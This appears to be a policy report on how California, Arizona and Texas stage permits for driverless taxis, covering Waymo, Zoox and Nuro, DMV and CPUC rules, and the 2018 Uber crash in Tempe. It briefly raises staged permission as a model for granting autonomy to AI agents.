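# Staged permits for driverless vehicles, and what they suggest for the autonomy of AI agents

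## Driverless cars, their regulators and the idea of staged permission

A person in San Diego who orders a Waymo in late November 2026 gets a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, charges a fare for the trip. The rider can honk the car's horn to find it at the curb and, once inside, call for urgent help through a prompt on a screen. The car keeps to surface streets even where a freeway would be quicker. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on November 11, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

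That ride required several permissions. The DMV decides whether and where a company's cars may use public roads without a human at the wheel, and it added San Diego to Waymo's area on November 21, 2025. Waymo then needed the consent of a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for pay. It applied in January with its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). CPUC staff checked the company's plan for protecting riders and approved the request on August 14 (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets the standards that the vehicle itself must meet and oversees recalls. Waymo did not need the consent of the city of San Diego.

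Waymo got all this in stages. According to the California DMV, it has had authority to test in the state with a trained person at the wheel since 2014, and it received a permit to test without one in October 2018. In August 2023 it won approval to charge for driverless rides, at first only in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Under staged permission, a company starts with a narrow authority, and regulators or legislators let it do more as evidence of safety builds up. Adam Holmes, an Ohio state representative who is sponsoring a driverless-car bill, described the pattern in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, saying that companies begin in a very small area and extend it as the cars become safer and more reliable. His description does not specify who judges that the cars have become safer, or on what evidence, and American states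 differ a good deal on both points.

### The driving system and the people around it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving while it is switched on. The California DMV's testing regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, divide that task into steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning maneuvers and signaling. Choosing the destination is not part of it, so someone who types in an address is still a passenger.

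SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). For taxis, the important distinctions are between levels 2, 3 and 4. At level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, summarises the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE now calls levels 1 and 2 "driver support" to stop people from mistaking them for automation.

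At level 3 the system does all the driving and the human may stop watching, but must take over when the system issues a request to intervene. At level 4 the system must cope even if no human responds to the request, which makes an empty driver's seat possible. This is the only real difference between the two definitions, which Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces in SAE's earlier wording.

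A level describes who has which job by design, not how well they do it. The joint international text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives the example of a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Similarly, a level 4 system that drives badly is still level 4. The level also stays the same when a company puts a human in the front seat to supervise.

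California requires that human, the safety driver, to sit in the driver's seat with the right class of license, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. Waymo notes in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) that its drivers may take over whenever they choose and are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. A clean record with safety drivers is therefore limited evidence that a car can drive safely without them, because it partly reflects people stepping in at difficult moments that a driverless car will have to handle alone.

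"Driverless" means that no safety driver is in the vehicle, but a driverless taxi may still depend on staff in an office. In the DMV's regulations, a remote assistant is someone outside the car who gives it information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but who does not drive it. Companies applying to the DMV must describe what triggers a call for assistance, what data the assistant receives, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. A remote driver, by contrast, brakes and steers in real time from somewhere else, and SAE does not regard that as a true form of automated driving, according to CleanTechnica. Remote help is not always enough when a high-speed road changes abruptly, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

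When the car cannot or should not go on, the system is supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. The definition does not require the car to be out of traffic. The regulations use a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a driverless car that stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, and San Diego's transit agency later cited the outage when it warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Stopping is usually cautious for a single car, but it is less obviously so when a whole fleet stops on the same evening.

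### The operating domain, and two ways to widen a permission

A level 4 system drives only within what regulators call its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the areas, road types, speeds, hours and weather that engineers designed it for or that regulators allow it to drive in. In California, the manufacturer sets out the domain in its application, and the DMV must approve it before the cars go into service.

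Waymo's domain for paid driverless service in August 2026 is a good example, and it is easier to understand when compared with the company's first driverless testing permit, from October 2018. The 2018 details come from Smart Cities Dive and Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The 2026 column is based on Waymo's own statement, except for the area, which is from CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

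| | Driverless testing, October 2018 | Paid driverless service, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Part of Silicon Valley, including Palo Alto | The whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California |
| Road type | City streets, rural roads, highways | The same, with freeways, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | Limits up to 65 mph | All speed limits |
| Hours | Day and night | Day and night |
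| Weather | Fog and light rain | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |

The domain limits where and in what conditions Waymo may drive, but the company can choose to avoid some of the permitted roads or weather. When the DMV enlarged the permitted area in November 2025, Waymo announced no timetable for serving all of it. A map of the permitted area therefore doesn't reliably show where customers can get a ride.

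A regulator can widen a company's permission in two ways. It can let the company remove the human driver, as California did when it allowed Waymo to test with safety drivers in 2014 and without them in 2018. It can also enlarge the domain in which the cars may operate, as the California DMV did on November 21, 2025. Until then, Waymo had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and to an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits in the south. The change extended the southern area to the Mexican border.

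The two need not change together. While Waymo carried paying passengers in driverless cars in California, it spent two years testing in Washington, D.C., with drivers on board, because the law there still requires them. Weather does link the two, however. The bar on snow and ice in Waymo's statement applies to driverless operation, so the acceptable weather depends on whether a person is at the wheel.

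Permission can also shrink in both domain and stage. The November 2026 order removed freeways from the domain of Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company therefore went back to an earlier stage on freeways, while its driverless service continued on ordinary streets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the rules, adopted in April 2026, that gave the DMV explicit power to make narrow cuts of this kind. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without suspending the whole permit.

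### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division NHTSA has set out in guidance for state legislatures. NHTSA writes and enforces safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and manages recalls nationwide. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal standards before they sell it. States license human drivers, register vehicles, and make and enforce traffic law. None of these federal functions resembles a staged permit, since NHTSA influences a vehicle's design before sale and deals with defects after they appear.

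Recalls are the regulatory action that robotaxi companies face most often. Infobae reported that Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars in November 2026 after 11 of them had entered closed freeway lanes since the beginning of October. Driving into a closed lane would once have been a matter for a traffic court, but here the fault was in the software and was treated as a product defect.

Driverless cars make it harder to separate state regulation of drivers from federal regulation of vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* noted some years ago that the roles of driver and vehicle were merging, and that Congress had not agreed on how far to change the division. A state that assesses whether an automated driving system drives well enough for its roads is doing the work of a licensing examiner, but the system is also vehicle equipment, which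 the federal government regulates. NHTSA's guidance urged states to leave the safety design and performance of such systems to the federal government. California nevertheless requires the DMV to be satisfied that a company's cars pose no unreasonable risk before the public can use them.

Federal rules for driverless vehicles are still limited. In November 2026, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* found a patchwork of state laws and no clear nationwide safety rules. The administration was working in July on requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In the autumn, NHTSA proposed changes to its lighting standard. Cars that only software can drive would no longer need a manual turn-signal control, and could carry optional cyan lamps to show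 that the system is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The proposal is typical of the traditional federal role and has little bearing on whether a car should be allowed downtown at night. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Souweidane, 2026) gives Congress the options of doing more, keeping the status quo or scaling back federal activity.

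California divides the state's share between two agencies. The DMV judges road safety, under a law of 2012. The CPUC's power comes from much older rules for charter carriers, businesses that drive people around for money, as Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*, a proposed ruling by one of its commissioners, explains. Its requirements concern the passenger. A company must submit a passenger safety plan that covers, among other things, how riders identify the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, what happens if someone hostile approaches, and how all this works for a blind rider or one with limited mobility. In May 2026 the staff went back to Waymo with further questions about children riding alone and about riders' safety during major disruptions. (The separate permits, and the tests for each, belong to the detail of California's system.)

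A question about the cars' effect on a city can fall outside both regulators' reviews. When Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve service in San Diego, the Metropolitan Transit System protested. It feared blocked trolley tracks and harm to the taxi trade, and it argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether such services come to them. CPUC staff found that none of these were proper grounds for a protest, because safe operation on the road is the business of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and taxi competition and local control are general policy questions for a separate rulemaking. The staff may have read their powers correctly, but the objection got no hearing on its merits in the proceeding that decided whether paid service would start.

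Ohio's bill would also create a single set of state rules to keep cities from writing their own. California's 2026 regulations give local officials one narrow power, which is to declare an area closed to autonomous vehicles in an emergency. The company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Washington, D.C., is the exception among cities because its council legislates for the whole District. A bill there would have companies move from testing with safety drivers to driverless testing and then to limited passenger service, with a cap of 800 vehicles across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

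### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human direction. Its scope of authority is the systems and data it may use, and the actions it may take, without asking a person.

Whoever runs such an agent must decide whether a person still has to approve its actions and how many systems it may access. Public agencies have made similar decisions about driverless cars for more than a decade, and outsiders can inspect the permits, crash reports and suspensions that followed. Can permission that grows with evidence be a model for deciding what AI agents may do unsupervised?

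## What California requires before each stage

California is the only state that makes a company drive a fixed number of test miles before it can get a permit, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's review of the rules the DMV adopted in April 2026. The miles are one part of a long application. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides also needs a separate set of permissions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

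### Three permits and four programs

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing, and for deployment, meaning operation outside a testing program. To run a passenger service, a company also needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind a limousine business holds, and admission to one of four CPUC programs for autonomous vehicles. The table combines the deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* with Sidley's account of the testing stages and Baker's description of the CPUC programs. The mileages are for ordinary cars.

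| Permission | Who may be in the car | Fares | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a driver | Safety driver; riders only with a CPUC permit | No | Financial cover for crash damages; qualified safety drivers | DMV |
| DMV: driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel; riders only with a CPUC permit | No | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver; safety case | DMV |
| DMV: deployment | Nobody at the wheel, or a driver if the system needs one | Only with CPUC deployment authority | 50,000 driverless test miles (with a driver, if the system needs one); safety case; a year of operating data | DMV |
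| CPUC: drivered pilot | Safety driver and riders | No | DMV testing permit; 30 days on the road | CPUC |
| CPUC: driverless pilot | Riders only | No | DMV driverless testing permit; 30 days on the road; passenger safety plan | CPUC |
| CPUC: drivered deployment | Safety driver and riders | Yes | DMV deployment permit; 30 days on the road | CPUC |
| CPUC: driverless deployment | Riders only | Yes | DMV deployment permit; 30 days on the road; passenger safety plan; map of the operating domain | The commissioners, by vote |

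The company must formally attest that its cars have spent 30 days on California roads under their DMV permit before they carry passengers.

The CPUC created the two pilots in May 2018, in decision D.18-05-043. General Motors, Lyft and an Uber subsidiary had petitioned for changes to the older passenger-carrier rules, and the April draft of CPUC's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018) addressed some of their requests. Two and a half years later, CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), D.20-11-046, allowed companies to charge fares. The CPUC issued the first driverless passenger permits in 2021. When it revised its reporting rules in 2024, it noted that driverless rides had not become widespread until late 2022.

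A company doesn't have to join any of the four programs if a human is driving. Tesla has a driver in every car of its California ride-hailing service, so the state treats it like a limousine company, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). It needed only the airport's consent to start serving San Jose's in October 2025. To remove the driver, it would need autonomous vehicle permissions from both agencies.

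### The DMV rules of April 28, 2026

The DMV proposed its new rules in April 2025 and revised them twice before adopting them a year later. Some provisions took effect on April 28, 2026, and the DMV phased in others over the following months, mainly on July 1. Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Since the same day, companies that run cars with no human operator on board have had to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link, according to a California Legislature analysis of Senate Bill 1246.

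The mileage requirement depends on the vehicle. For an ordinary driverless car, the company must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver and then another 50,000 with nobody at the wheel before it can apply for deployment. If the system will always need a person in the driver's seat, the company needs only the 50,000 miles with a driver. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles at each stage.

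For cars, these miles must be driven on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain," so a company that wants to run on freeways and city streets, by day and by night, has to test in all of those settings. But the clause sets no minimum for any one of them. A company could drive most of the 50,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and a few hundred on freeways, and the DMV would have to notice and ask for more, which the rules allow. The miles must also be driven in California, because they count only under a California testing permit and the clause for cars makes no allowance for driving elsewhere.

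Heavy trucks have to cover 500,000 miles at each stage, or a million in total. For trucks, the DMV does accept up to 400,000 miles per stage from other states, as long as the company submits the same reports it would have filed in California. At least 100,000 miles per stage must be in California, in the domain where the trucks will work. The allowance makes sense because California barred autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and the truck companies had meanwhile gained experience in places such as Texas.

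Trucks also face limits after testing. They may operate only on specified routes, and they must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless those roads are on a direct route to a depot, fueling station or similar site. The California DMV defined "direct route" to keep trucks from detouring through residential areas, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Large passenger vehicles remain excluded, except for small buses that a public body or university operates.

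According to research Sidley quotes, it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. The 50,000-mile requirement is far below that, and works better as a minimum amount of practice before the DMV considers the rest of the application.

Most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The DMV wants it to cover five subjects:

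- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a component fails;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a car that detects a row of cones but misjudges which lane they close;
- the safety of the artificial intelligence itself;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety, which takes in the company's procedures and staff.

The law firm Covington counts 14 key safety areas that the supporting evidence must address. If an item of the required core safety information does not apply, the company must justify leaving it out. The DMV may call in outside experts to help review the case.

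The safety case is a bigger change than the mileage. For nearly a decade NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them, and Covington describes the submissions as mostly high-level narrative. California now requires a safety case, and an official has to evaluate it. The DMV did not accept some companies' objection that its version went further than the industry's own definitions of a safety case, including the one in UL 4600, a technical standard for autonomous products.

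An application to deploy a level 4 system must also include the miles driven in the proposed domain, the crash reports sent to NHTSA in the past year, and every hard-braking event and immobilization in that period. Instead of immobilizations, a company with a level 3 system reports failures that affected the driving.

The DMV's final decision is a matter of judgment. It must give public notice of a deployment application and be satisfied from the testing that the system, in the words Covington quotes, "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury." The rules do not define "unreasonable risk" by a crash rate, a comparison with human drivers, or anything else, so two officials could read the same file and reach different answers without either breaking a rule. Testing permits also depend on judgment, because the DMV must approve any application it finds "sufficient."

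Once its cars are on the road, a company must keep reporting miles, collisions, hard braking, immobilizations and system failures. Much of this overlaps with what it already has to report to NHTSA. A company that receives a notice of noncompliance from the police has 72 hours to tell the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the car's behavior put people in danger. The DMV can also demand information about risky driving without a police notice. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. Remote drivers need their own permit. The first draft of the rules would have required one for remote assistants too, but the final rules require only a valid driver's license.

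The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard. It can now also restrict a fleet without suspending the permit. A company's CPUC authority lapses automatically when the DMV suspends or revokes its permit, but not when the DMV only restricts its fleet. Waymo's paid rides on ordinary streets could therefore continue after the November freeway order without a new CPUC ruling.

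The rules may not last in this form. The California Teamsters have promised to sue, and Covington points out that NHTSA's authority over vehicle equipment may override some of the design requirements, such as a visible sign that the automated system is engaged. A bill before Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would go much further, barring states from restricting the introduction of a driving system into interstate commerce if its manufacturer had developed a safety case.

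### Enlarging a permission

To expand its territory, a company with a deployment permit files an amendment with the DMV rather than starting again. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require an amendment, including the level of automation and the days on which the cars operate.

The company must identify the new domain precisely and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. It must also submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the domain. For heavy trucks the minimum is 250,000 miles, of which up to 200,000 may be in other states.

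A weakness of the rule for cars is that the 25,000 miles of testing can be done with or without a safety driver, and the data behind the updated safety case can come from simulation as well as from the road. The mileage rule would therefore let a company add freeways to its driverless service even if all its freeway testing had been done with a safety driver. Truck companies have less freedom, because at least 50,000 of their additional miles must be driverless and in California. The DMV can still ask a car company for more evidence, and might well do so for a change as large as freeways, but it isn't required to.

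The second step for a paid driverless service is at the CPUC, where companies make requests through advice letters. A company's first request to charge for driverless rides is a Tier 3 letter, which staff review before drafting a resolution for the commissioners to vote on. Later requests to enlarge the service's domain are Tier 2 letters, which staff can approve without a vote. These must include a revised passenger safety plan for the larger domain. Other parties can protest, and the filings are public. In the driverless pilot, where rides are free, the company only has to inform the CPUC of a changed domain within one business day.

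The passenger review alone took six and a half months for Waymo's 2026 expansion. The company filed its letter on January 28 and a supplement on May 15, and staff approved the request in August (CPUC, 2026). The DMV's 25,000-mile requirement did not apply because the DMV had cleared the same areas the year before, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

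Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reported that the request was suspended at one point. Staff commonly suspend advice letters to give themselves more time, and the company keeps its existing authority, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026). So the company can keep operating in the old area while it waits for approval to operate in the new one.

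The two reviews barely overlap, since the CPUC examines the passenger's trip and relies on the DMV for the safety of the driving. But the CPUC does get some information about the driving. Since a November 2024 decision, companies have had to file trip-level reports that include traffic citations and stoppages, and to send the CPUC any collision report within a day, at the same time as they send it to NHTSA, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

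The division works least well for harm to people outside the car. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may be safe for its passenger, so a good passenger safety plan can do little to address the problem. In a September 2023 filing, San Francisco's transportation agency and two other city and county bodies argued that the CPUC has a statutory duty to protect the public as well as passengers (SFMTA, 2023). The DMV's 2026 rules address part of the problem by requiring reports on immobilized cars and imposing duties toward first responders.

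### The CPUC's decision of December 3, 2026

The CPUC addressed several gaps in its own rules on December 3, 2026, when it voted 5-0 to adopt decision D.26-12-001. Baker had published the proposal in September. The adopted text requires less paperwork than the proposal in at least two places, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla. Its article mostly lists what Tesla requested and received, but it cites the decision's orders one by one.

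**Airports.** Until December, a driverless pilot could not serve airports, although a paid driverless service could if the airport agreed. Baker proposed to lift this ban, with conditions. Before its first airport trip, a company with a driverless service would have to submit the airport's written permission, proof that its DMV domain covered the airport's roads, and a safety plan revised to cover the risks to passengers there. It would then need written approval from CPUC staff, who would publish the airport's permission.

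The adopted decision opens airports to all four programs, but the company only has to email the CPUC a notice that the airport has agreed. Staff may publish the permission but do not have to. The CPUC also added no new reporting on airport trips, though Los Angeles's transportation department, a taxi workers' group and a labor union had all wanted it. In practice the airport becomes the main judge of whether the service is acceptable, because it controls its own curbs and can refuse or attach conditions. But it may well care more about congestion than about how a rider reaches help from inside the car.

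**Published operating domains.** The public could already see the domain of a paid driverless service, because it is part of the advice letter. The CPUC has now extended publication to the driverless pilot and to drivered deployment. Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla argued that the DMV already handles this information, and Tesla added that the details were trade secrets. The commissioners rejected both arguments, although staff may simply link to the DMV's page. Baker lists what must be public: a map, the cities and counties, the hours, the types of road, the weather and the range of speeds. A resident can use this to find out whether driverless cars may come down their street at night. The trade-secret objection is hard to accept because nothing on the list shows how the software works.

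**Reinstatement.** The CPUC's earlier decisions differed on what happens after a suspension. Under the 2018 decision, the Commission itself had to determine that a pilot could safely resume. Under the 2020 decision, a deployment permit stayed suspended at least until the DMV restored its own permit, but the decision left open whether the CPUC then had to act.

The parties disagreed mainly about how much further review the second agency should do before reinstating a permit. Waymo wanted staff to handle reinstatements. Zoox suggested that staff could handle isolated incidents, but the commissioners should examine systemic problems that put passengers at risk. San Francisco's transportation agency and its airport would have let staff reinstate only a pilot with a safety driver, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the Commission.

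Baker's proposal required the company to show CPUC staff that it had resolved whatever caused the suspension. Staff could then restore the permission, or refer a novel or disputed case to the commissioners. In the adopted version, the DMV's reinstatement can be enough by itself unless there is a passenger-safety issue within the CPUC's jurisdiction. This avoids a second review when the fault was purely in the driving, but it makes the DMV's review more important. Someone also still has to decide whether a failure concerned driving or passengers. A collision with a pedestrian might look like a driving matter but also involve passenger safety if the people on board could not get out or contact anyone.

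**The 30-day attestation.** When Waymo added Los Angeles to its service, it did not have to attest to another 30 days on the road, and Baker proposed keeping that approach for every program. He reasoned that the requirement was meant to give a new fleet some experience in California before it carried passengers, and that a company already operating there has that experience. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted a new attestation for certain changes, such as adding a new type of road like freeways. San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted one whenever a change materially affected the passenger safety plan.

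Teslarati's account of the adopted decision does not mention the attestation. The CPUC did not require one for changes of domain before December, so it would require one now only if the commissioners had added the requirement against Baker's advice.

Baker's reasoning is sound for a new neighborhood with familiar streets. It is weaker for freeways, because long experience downtown is little guide to how a car will handle a lane closure at 65 miles per hour. The DMV's 25,000-mile rule now provides some of what Los Angeles wanted. But the DMV accepted miles driven with a safety driver, and a month of driverless freeway trips without passengers would have provided the missing evidence of how the cars perform without one.

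### From the first test car to a paid ride

Suppose a new company brings 20 cars to San Jose and drives each one 100 miles a day. It first needs a DMV permit to test with safety drivers. To get the permit, it has to train the drivers and show that it could pay $5 million for damage in a crash, the amount set in the DMV's 2018 rules. At 2,000 miles a day, the fleet completes its first 50,000 miles in 25 days. After 30 days, the company can make the attestation and apply for the CPUC's drivered pilot, which would let it give free rides to the public.

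The company then submits its safety case to the DMV and applies to test without drivers. If the DMV approves, the same 20 cars need another 25 days to drive the second 50,000 miles. Meanwhile, the company can write a passenger safety plan and apply for the driverless pilot, in which riders would travel without a driver and still pay nothing.

The company next needs a DMV deployment permit, which requires an updated safety case, the record of crashes, hard braking and immobilizations, and the finding on unreasonable risk. Once it has the permit, the company files a Tier 3 letter with the CPUC. Staff review the safety plan, other parties may protest, and the commissioners vote. If they approve, the company can start charging fares.

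The driving in this example takes less than two months. Real companies take far longer, so the mileage requirement probably isn't what holds them up. Nuro, which makes driving software, started supervised tests of a robotaxi with the carmaker Lucid and with Uber in December 2025. The cars began driving without anyone at the wheel only on November 24, 2026, in Palo Alto and three neighboring cities, according to De Boer's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*. Some of those 11 months presumably went to engineering that no regulator had asked for. Uber employees are to ride next, and the partners hope to open the service to customers in early 2027.

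Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has gone further than Nuro but still cannot charge for rides in California. It holds the CPUC's drivered and driverless pilot permits, and its cars have no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox has offered free rides in San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025 and had carried more than a million riders there by November 2026, according to Canyon News' *Zoox Launches First Robotaxi Rides In Santa Monica*. A "pilot" can therefore be a large operation, and a ban on fares does not by itself keep a company small if its owner can afford to give rides away. In Santa Monica, where Zoox started on November 19, only its employees and their friends and families can ride. It plans to open a public waitlist next year.

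Zoox also needed federal approval for this design because NHTSA's vehicle standards assume a human driver. At the end of July 2026, the agency allowed Zoox to put its cars into limited commercial use, the first such approval for robotaxis without human controls, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The approval covers up to 2,500 vehicles over the next two years, and Zoox may charge for rides only where it also has state and local permission (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels and losing the brake*).

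The CPUC's older rules also fit the car badly. They include a 19-point inspection meant for limousines and other chauffeured vehicles, and Zoox needed an exemption because its cars have no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. Baker proposed ending the need for such exemptions wherever state and federal law do not require the equipment.

The December decision helps Zoox a little by letting its pilot serve airports that consent, if the DMV has approved the roads. To charge fares, Zoox still needs driverless deployment authority from the CPUC, which requires a DMV deployment permit. Baker noted in September that data on the risks to passengers in purpose-built vehicles like Zoox's was limited, and he put off any larger policy change for them. For now, a company that adds a new type of vehicle to its service must file an updated plan for telling passengers what to expect and obtaining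 their consent.

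## How Arizona and Texas admit driverless cars

Arizona and Texas both require much less of a company than California does before it removes the driver. The company has to file some written statements about its cars, but it doesn't have to complete a set number of test miles, submit a safety case or pass a separate safety review before charging fares. In California, Zoox had to ask the CPUC for an exemption because its cars have no mirrors or windshield wipers. Arizona wrote that exemption into state law in 2021 for any fully autonomous car that a person cannot drive.

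### Arizona's two orders and its 2021 law

Arizona's first rules came from Governor Doug Ducey's Executive Order 2015-09, signed in August 2015. The order told state agencies to support the testing of autonomous vehicles. A licensed person working for the company testing the car had to monitor it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. That person could be outside the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, noted in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the order did not tell the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) to require applications.

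When Uber moved test cars from California to Arizona in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised the state's lack of special requirements to other companies. Its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) said that "there are no special permits or licensing required." Uber had rejected California's demand that it license and register its cars as test vehicles, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

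Ducey issued his second order, 2018-04, on March 1, 2018. The newspaper described its rules as stricter, while Fortune (2018) reported that it allowed fully autonomous cars to operate with no human behind the wheel. Both descriptions are fair, because a company could now run a car with nobody inside but had to tell ADOT in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and satisfied the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

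Ducey's chief of staff told the Arizona Daily Star that only one or two companies had operated on a large scale in 2015, and that many more were now asking to come. Another aide said the state wanted to keep out "Joe's Driverless Car Company" and its bad technology. But the new paperwork applied only to cars with nobody inside. Companies that kept a person on board just had to obey the ordinary law.

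The legislature turned much of the second order into a statute in 2021. HB 2813 passed the House 59-0 and the Senate 26-1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. The current text, the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, requires two documents before a company removes the driver. One is a plan for how police and the car will deal with each other, which must cover everything in a protocol the state police issued in May 2018. The other is a written statement acknowledging four things:

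- where federal law requires it, the driving system complies with federal law and safety standards, and the car carries the required labels, including a reference to any federal exemption;
- if the system fails and can no longer do the whole task of driving in its operating domain, the car will reach a minimal risk condition;
- the car is capable of obeying Arizona's traffic and vehicle safety laws, and whoever submits the statement may receive the ticket if it does not;
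- the car meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

ADOT's checklist, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, lists no further requirements. The statute doesn't require ADOT to test any of these claims or to approve the statement. The NTSB found that, under the 2018 order, the department had no process for verifying what companies told it. The statute did not create one. Norman, of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group, writes in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane* (2025) that 13 companies have "obtained permission" from the state. ADOT's page, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*, more accurately lists companies that "have submitted."

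A company that keeps a safety driver in the car does not have to file a statement under this section. The driver must have a license and be able to take over. A company that carries paying passengers follows the rules for ride-hailing businesses such as Uber and Lyft. Cities and counties cannot add their own taxes or requirements, although airports can.

Arizona has two ways to stop a driverless car, one much faster than the other. If a company hasn't filed its documents, ADOT can immediately order it to cease operating until it does. If the problem is safety, ADOT must follow the Arizona Revised Statutes' *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025). ADOT may first ask for information. If it then finds that a car is "not in safe mechanical condition" and endangers people, it can send a notice of intent to suspend the car's registration or restrict its operation. The company then has a set time to certify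 that it has dealt with the problem and explain how. ADOT can suspend the registration if the company doesn't certify this or if ADOT finds the certification untrue. It must lift the suspension once the company files the required certification. A company that disputes the finding can ask for a hearing, which must be held within 60 days.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The driving system was in control, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

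The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at about 45 mph. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

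With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second at that point, and not to brake in an emergency just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The safety driver, who was supposed to deal with such situations, was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

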